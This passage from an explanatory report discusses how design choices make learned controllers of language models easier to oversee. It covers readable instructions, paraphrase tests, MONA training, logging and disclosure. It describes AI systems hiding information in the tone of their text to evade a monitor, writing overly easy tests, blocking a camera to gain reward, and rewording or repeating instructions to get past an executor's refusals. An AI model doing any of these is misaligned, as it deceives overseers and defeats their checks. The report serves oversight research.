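How hard a controller is to audit depends partly on how its developers build it. They decide what form its instructions take, what it can remember, what earns reward and what the system records. Most options that make oversight easier also reduce performance somewhat or cost money, and all of them can fail.

### A menu of readable instructions

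In the simplest readable interface, the controller picks one sentence from a fixed list. Zhang, Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Select-to-Act*, trained such a system on RTFM, a 10-by-10 grid game in which the player must use a written guide to beat monsters. They split the guide into at most 64 sentences. Every ten moves, a selector scores each sentence against the current state and picks one, and a lower-level policy acts on it until the next choice.

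In the hardest version with one monster, the system won 79 percent of games, compared with 63 percent for the best earlier method. With two monsters, the figures were 29 and 24 percent. The one-monster results varied by 15 to 18 points between training runs, so the size of that gap is uncertain. The system did noticeably worse when it picked a new sentence at every move than when it kept one for 5 to 20 moves. Keeping each sentence longer also helps overseers, because they have fewer instructions to read and more behaviour to compare with each one.

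The weakness is that the lower-level policy receives the sentence only as 256 numbers, produced by a small frozen language network and a trainable layer. Training adjusts both this layer and the policy, so a log could show a sentence about collecting a weapon while the policy has learned to treat those numbers as a signal for something else. Zhang and colleagues give the selector a small bonus when the sentence's numbers resemble those for the states that follow. But training shapes both sets of numbers, so a close match doesn't ensure that the English still describes the behaviour.

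If the executor is a frozen language model, a firm can avoid this drift by passing it the actual words. A short menu of instructions may be too coarse, however, as the 13 fixed instructions in Werewolf were.

### Free text and the paraphrase test

Free text can express more than a menu, but it leaves more room for hidden messages. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), one arose by accident during training. A language model assessed invented loan applications in two steps. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. In the data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

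The model learned to convey nationality through tone. One applicant was a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year, and the rewritten text described her debt burden as very low. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the new text included a warning that the same figures left her very little to spare. The monitor's penalties stayed close to zero. In one run the researchers reversed the penalty by mistake, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still used tone. A hidden code can therefore develop without pressure from a monitor.

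The paraphrase test is meant to detect such codes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends rewording a chain of thought while keeping its apparent meaning, then checking whether performance drops. A drop suggests that performance depended partly on the exact wording. The firm in the customer example could apply the test to its controller's instructions. It would have another model reword "reassure the customer and avoid specifics" as "calm the customer down and leave out the details", then compare renewals among simulated customers. It should also try an instruction with a different meaning. If the replies hardly change, the instruction's meaning has little effect on what the executor writes.

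Passing the paraphrase test gives only limited reassurance. A paraphrase that preserved the tone of the loan summaries would have preserved the code too. Farquhar and colleagues found the code by changing the nationality and observing the decisions, so they had to suspect nationality first. Performance can also drop when there is no code, since an executor may just follow familiar phrasing better. The firm could check for this by rewording instructions written by its own staff, which should contain no code, and seeing whether performance still drops.

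Menu choices can also carry hidden information. Suppose a menu has 16 items but only four distinct meanings, each in four wordings. Every choice carries two bits that a reader would overlook, or 80 bits over 40 contacts. Software can remove these bits by replacing each item with a standard wording before the executor sees it. With free text, the firm could have another model reword every instruction during both training and use, so the controller never benefits from a particular phrasing. This adds a model call to every step and may lose some useful nuance.

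When the controller changes activations, there is no text to reword. A translator between the layers that turned each change into text and back would not necessarily fix this. Under Redwood Research's rules for opaque serial depth, text does not count as readable if heavy training has optimised it to encode a network's activations. The rules also exclude text that developers train by backpropagation, which passes small numerical corrections back through the words themselves. These corrections needn't match any change in meaning that a person would recognise.

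### Memory that people can read

The retention controller's memory is a vector of 256 32-bit numbers, or 8,192 bits that nobody can read directly. The firm could instead clear the vector after each contact and give the controller a short form about the customer, with fields such as the topic of the last question and whether the firm answered it. Twelve fields with four possible values each would hold 24 bits. Under Redwood Research's rules, memories stored as text don't add to a system's opaque serial depth, but each opaque memory in a chain does.

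If a frozen language model fills in the form from the correspondence, the entries keep their ordinary meaning and staff can check them against the emails. But if the controller writes the entries and training rewards whatever helps renewals, an entry like "last question: delivery" could come to mean something else.

These choices would probably reduce performance. In Sokoban, agents with memory outperformed deeper ones without it, and a form would discard any pattern that its designers hadn't thought of. The firm can measure the form's effect by training one controller with the vector and one with the form. If renewals are the same, it has little reason to keep the vector. If the form does worse, the comparison alone won't show whether the difference comes from harmless details or from a strategy the firm would have rejected.

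The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer designs that need written reasoning "all else equal". In practice, the options often differ in other ways, and the brief does not specify how much performance a developer should give up. Readable memory also would not remove the habit of sending vague replies to price questions, because that habit needs no memory.

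### A separate reward for each layer

Developers can also write down more of what they want from each layer. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, do this for agents that choose subtasks and then carry them out. Their rewards are

$$r_H(o^-, s, o) = r_{\text{task}}(s,o) + \tilde r_H(o^-, s, o), \qquad r_L(s,o,a) = r_{\text{sub}}(s,o,a) + \tilde r_L(s,o,a).$$

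The upper layer receives $r_H$ for choosing subtask $o$ in state $s$ after subtask $o^-$. The lower layer receives $r_L$ for taking action $a$ while it works on $o$. The terms $r_{\text{task}}$ and $r_{\text{sub}}$ reward completing the work, and the terms with a tilde express how people want the agent to do that work.

A conventional "flat" reward depends only on the state and the action. Qian and colleagues prove that it can express less. Suppose the agent should alternate between delivering apples and eggs. It might be in the same state and take the same action after delivering either one, so a flat reward has to score both cases equally.

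They had GPT-4o turn English preferences into reward code, trained agents on the results, and kept those that still completed the task. In a rescue simulation, the agent had to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another and avoid hazards while carrying them. In a household simulation, it had to alternate between apples and eggs and stay away from a stool when handling eggs. In a cooking game, it had to chop ingredients in a given order. The table shows the share of agents that followed all the preferences as well as possible:

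| Task | Task reward only | Flat reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 0% | 13% | 69% |
| Household | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| Cooking | 0% | 10% | 93% |

Each figure for the generated rewards covers at most 24 agents. The rescue and household tasks favour separate rewards by design, because a flat reward cannot express the preferences about order. The cooking task is a fairer comparison because a flat reward could have expressed the chopping order, though only one of GPT-4o's attempts did so correctly. In a study with 30 people, those who watched the cooking agents gave the ones trained with separate rewards 4.5 out of 5 for keeping to the order, and the ones trained with flat rewards 1.7. None of the agents used a language model to act.

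This helps an overseer because the controller's preferences start out as a short program, with a line for each rule. For example, the firm could add a penalty of 0.05 whenever the controller sends a vague reply to a price question. In the earlier calculation, the probability of renewal was 0.70 after a clear reply to such a question at contact 40 and 0.74 after a vague one. The penalty lowers the value of the vague reply to 0.69, so the controller sends the clear one.

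However, the penalty makes price questions less valuable to the controller, which gives it more reason to prevent them. Suppose contact 39 is about something else. A price question at contact 40 is now worth 0.70 instead of 0.74, so the two drafts at contact 39 are worth

$$Q(\text{clear}) = 0.5\times 0.70 + 0.5\times 0.82 = 0.76, \qquad Q(\text{vague}) = 0.25\times 0.70+0.75\times 0.82 = 0.79.$$

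The firm has corrected the behaviour it thought of, but it has also strengthened the incentive to be vague, which it hadn't considered. The advantage of being vague at contact 39 has grown from 0.02 to 0.03.

### Rewarding a step for how it looks to an overseer

This problem arises because ordinary reinforcement learning credits each choice with what happens later. Farquhar and colleagues remove that credit. An ordinary agent learns to choose the action that maximises the left-hand expression below, and an agent trained with their method, MONA, learns to maximise the right-hand one:

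$$r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[v(s_{i+1})\big] \qquad\text{versus}\qquad r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a).$$

Here $v(s_{i+1})$ is the expected reward from all later steps. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) replaces it with $r^A$, an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its results. The agent is trained to look only one step ahead, and any foresight comes from the overseer.

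At contact 39, the retention controller would no longer gain from making a price question less likely. It would choose the vague draft only if the overseer approved of it. At contact 40, renewal is an immediate reward, so a vague reply would keep its advantage of 0.04. The overseer would have to prefer the clear reply by more than that, or the firm would have to leave renewals out of the reward.

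Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the loan task, agents trained with MONA did about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect their decisions. In a programming task, a model wrote tests and then code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. It earned more reward than the model trained with MONA but did worse on a separate set of good tests.

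In the last setting, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Agents given ordinary training learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that ordinary training produced this behaviour 91.5 percent of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7 percent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent.

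That MONA result relied on a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced it with a trained classifier, the best run still showed no cheating, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. These runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn to cheat at it, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that trained overseers are safe.

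Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows a risk of relying on a frozen executor. They passed each rewritten loan application to a frozen model and used the result of that model's decision as the approval. The hidden code came back. The trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model responded to that tone. If the firm based its approval on whether simulated customers renewed, it would allow the same kind of hidden signalling. Approval has to depend on whether the overseer thinks a step is a good idea.

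This limits what the system can learn. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, a brilliant Go move that experts at first took for a mistake and that an overseer would probably not have approved. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and fix most cheating. MONA also doesn't protect against a single step that looks good but isn't. For example, if the firm's staff like warm, vague messages, the controller will learn to send them.

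### A language model as a conscience

An older approach lets a language model judge the controller's options. In MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark of text adventures, Pan found that agents trained for reward behaved less ethically than random ones. GPT-4 helped label 572,322 scenes for 13 kinds of ethical violation and for effects on people's welfare and power. These labels made it possible to compare the harm an agent did in 30 test games with the average over 1,000 random playthroughs.

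The researchers restrained the reward-trained agents by having a language model estimate how harmful each written action was and lowering the agents' scores for harmful ones. The controller still chose actions by number, but the language model could discourage choices based on their meaning. The researchers also tested agents that were themselves language models. One identified killing a character called Renfrew as a way to earn an achievement, but did not choose it because its prompt told it to behave ethically. These simple measures improved behaviour, though Pan still describes a trade-off between ethics and reward.

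The retention firm could use a similar judge to screen out drafts that contain lies or threats. This would do little to reduce vagueness, because the judge would score each message on its own and would not mark down a vague one that is polite and accurate.

### What to record

Nobody can reconstruct a controller's options later unless the system saved them. For each contact, the firm should keep the controller's inputs, the drafts it rejected, and the score it gave each draft. The rejected drafts provide the baseline for detecting a preference. If training produced a critic, the firm should also log the critic's estimate of the chance of renewal before and after each message. A reviewer could then look for messages that raised the estimate without answering the customer's question.

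The log should also include any extra predictions, such as whether a customer has understood the price rise. If the controller repeatedly chose drafts that it predicted customers would misunderstand, that would be a strong reason to investigate, though not proof of why it chose them.

The log needs little storage. With 10,000 customers, 40 contacts each and eight 100-token drafts per contact, the drafts come to 320 million tokens, or about 1.3 gigabytes of text. All the memory vectors would add about 0.4 gigabytes. Privacy is a more serious concern, since the log also has to include customers' correspondence.

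The law may not require any of this. According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), US state laws require AI developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep. A firm could report a problem with its controller but have kept no evidence for an investigator to examine.

The controller's reward should not depend on reviewers' verdicts. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. A controller that lost reward whenever a reviewer flagged a message could learn to mislead customers in ways that reviewers don't notice.

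### Whether an executor's refusal helps

A language model can refuse or question an instruction, which offers some protection when the instruction is harmful in itself, such as an instruction to tell customers that they cannot cancel. When the controller only picks among finished drafts, the language model never receives an instruction that it could refuse.

An executor that sees one step at a time also has little basis for objecting. The frozen model in the loan experiment received plausible summaries and made biased decisions, with nothing in its input to indicate a problem. The retention firm's executor would be in the same position if the controller prompted it 40 separate times for a brief, friendly reply.

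A controller trained on reward can also learn to get around refusals, as it would any other obstacle. If the executor refuses a blunt instruction but accepts a softer one with the same effect, training will favour the softer one. Repeating an instruction can also work, since an executor that independently refuses each attempt 90 percent of the time will comply at least once in ten attempts with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65 percent.

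To make refusal more useful, the firm could show the executor the customer's whole history and the controller's recent instructions, and tell it that the controller is trained on renewals. It could also treat a refusal as final, so the controller can't try again. The executor's questions should go to a member of staff, because a controller that doesn't use language can't explain itself. All this takes longer and costs more, and a cautious executor will sometimes hold up harmless messages. But an executor that knows the history and the goal might notice that the customer has asked three times for the new price and nobody has given it.

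### The case for disclosure, and the objections

Customers and regulators usually can't tell whether a product contains this kind of controller. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems undermine accountability when people cannot monitor them. Several proposals would have developers report how monitorable their systems are.

Davies and Bearman suggest five things to disclose:

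- access to raw reasoning for qualified outsiders, with relevant details of the architecture
- how readable the reasoning is
- how faithfully it reflects what the model computes
- how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitors
- how much better monitors do with the reasoning than without it

When they checked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all three fully reported the last item and partly reported the other four.

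These indicators would miss the problem in the customer example. The executor could write clear, faithful reasoning and score highly on all of them, while the controller that decides what customers receive would not appear in the report, except perhaps under architecture.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, and ideally whether AI systems use activations to communicate or to store shared memories. Outside evaluators would verify the reports, possibly by interviewing employees instead of inspecting the design. But the proposal covers only general-purpose models near the frontier, so it might not apply to a firm that trained a small controller to direct a rented model.

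Developers have reasons to resist disclosure. Details of an architecture are commercially valuable and can leak, and competitors can train their own models on raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to trusted evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend that developers publish internal reasoning, because outside pressure could lead them to make it more presentable but less faithful. Disclosure also doesn't oblige anyone to act. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models but still released it.

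Defining what to disclose may be harder. A rule that covered every learned component people can't read would include spam filters and most recommendation systems. A threshold based on opaque serial depth would miss the retention controller and Fugu's selection head, which is shallow. A narrower rule could cover any learned component that was trained on outcomes and determines what a language model is asked to do or which of its outputs people receive. That would include both controllers but also many harmless selectors, so the required report should be short and state what the component chooses, what reward trained it, what it stores between choices, and which records the firm keeps.

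The reward is the most useful item on that list and probably the one firms least want to publish. Davies and Bearman left information about training out of their main indicators because it is commercially sensitive and hard for outsiders to verify. That is a reasonable compromise for a large language model trained in many stages, but a controller's reward may fit in a single sentence. A regulator would learn more about the retention system from "1 if the customer still subscribes" than from any amount of the executor's reasoning.
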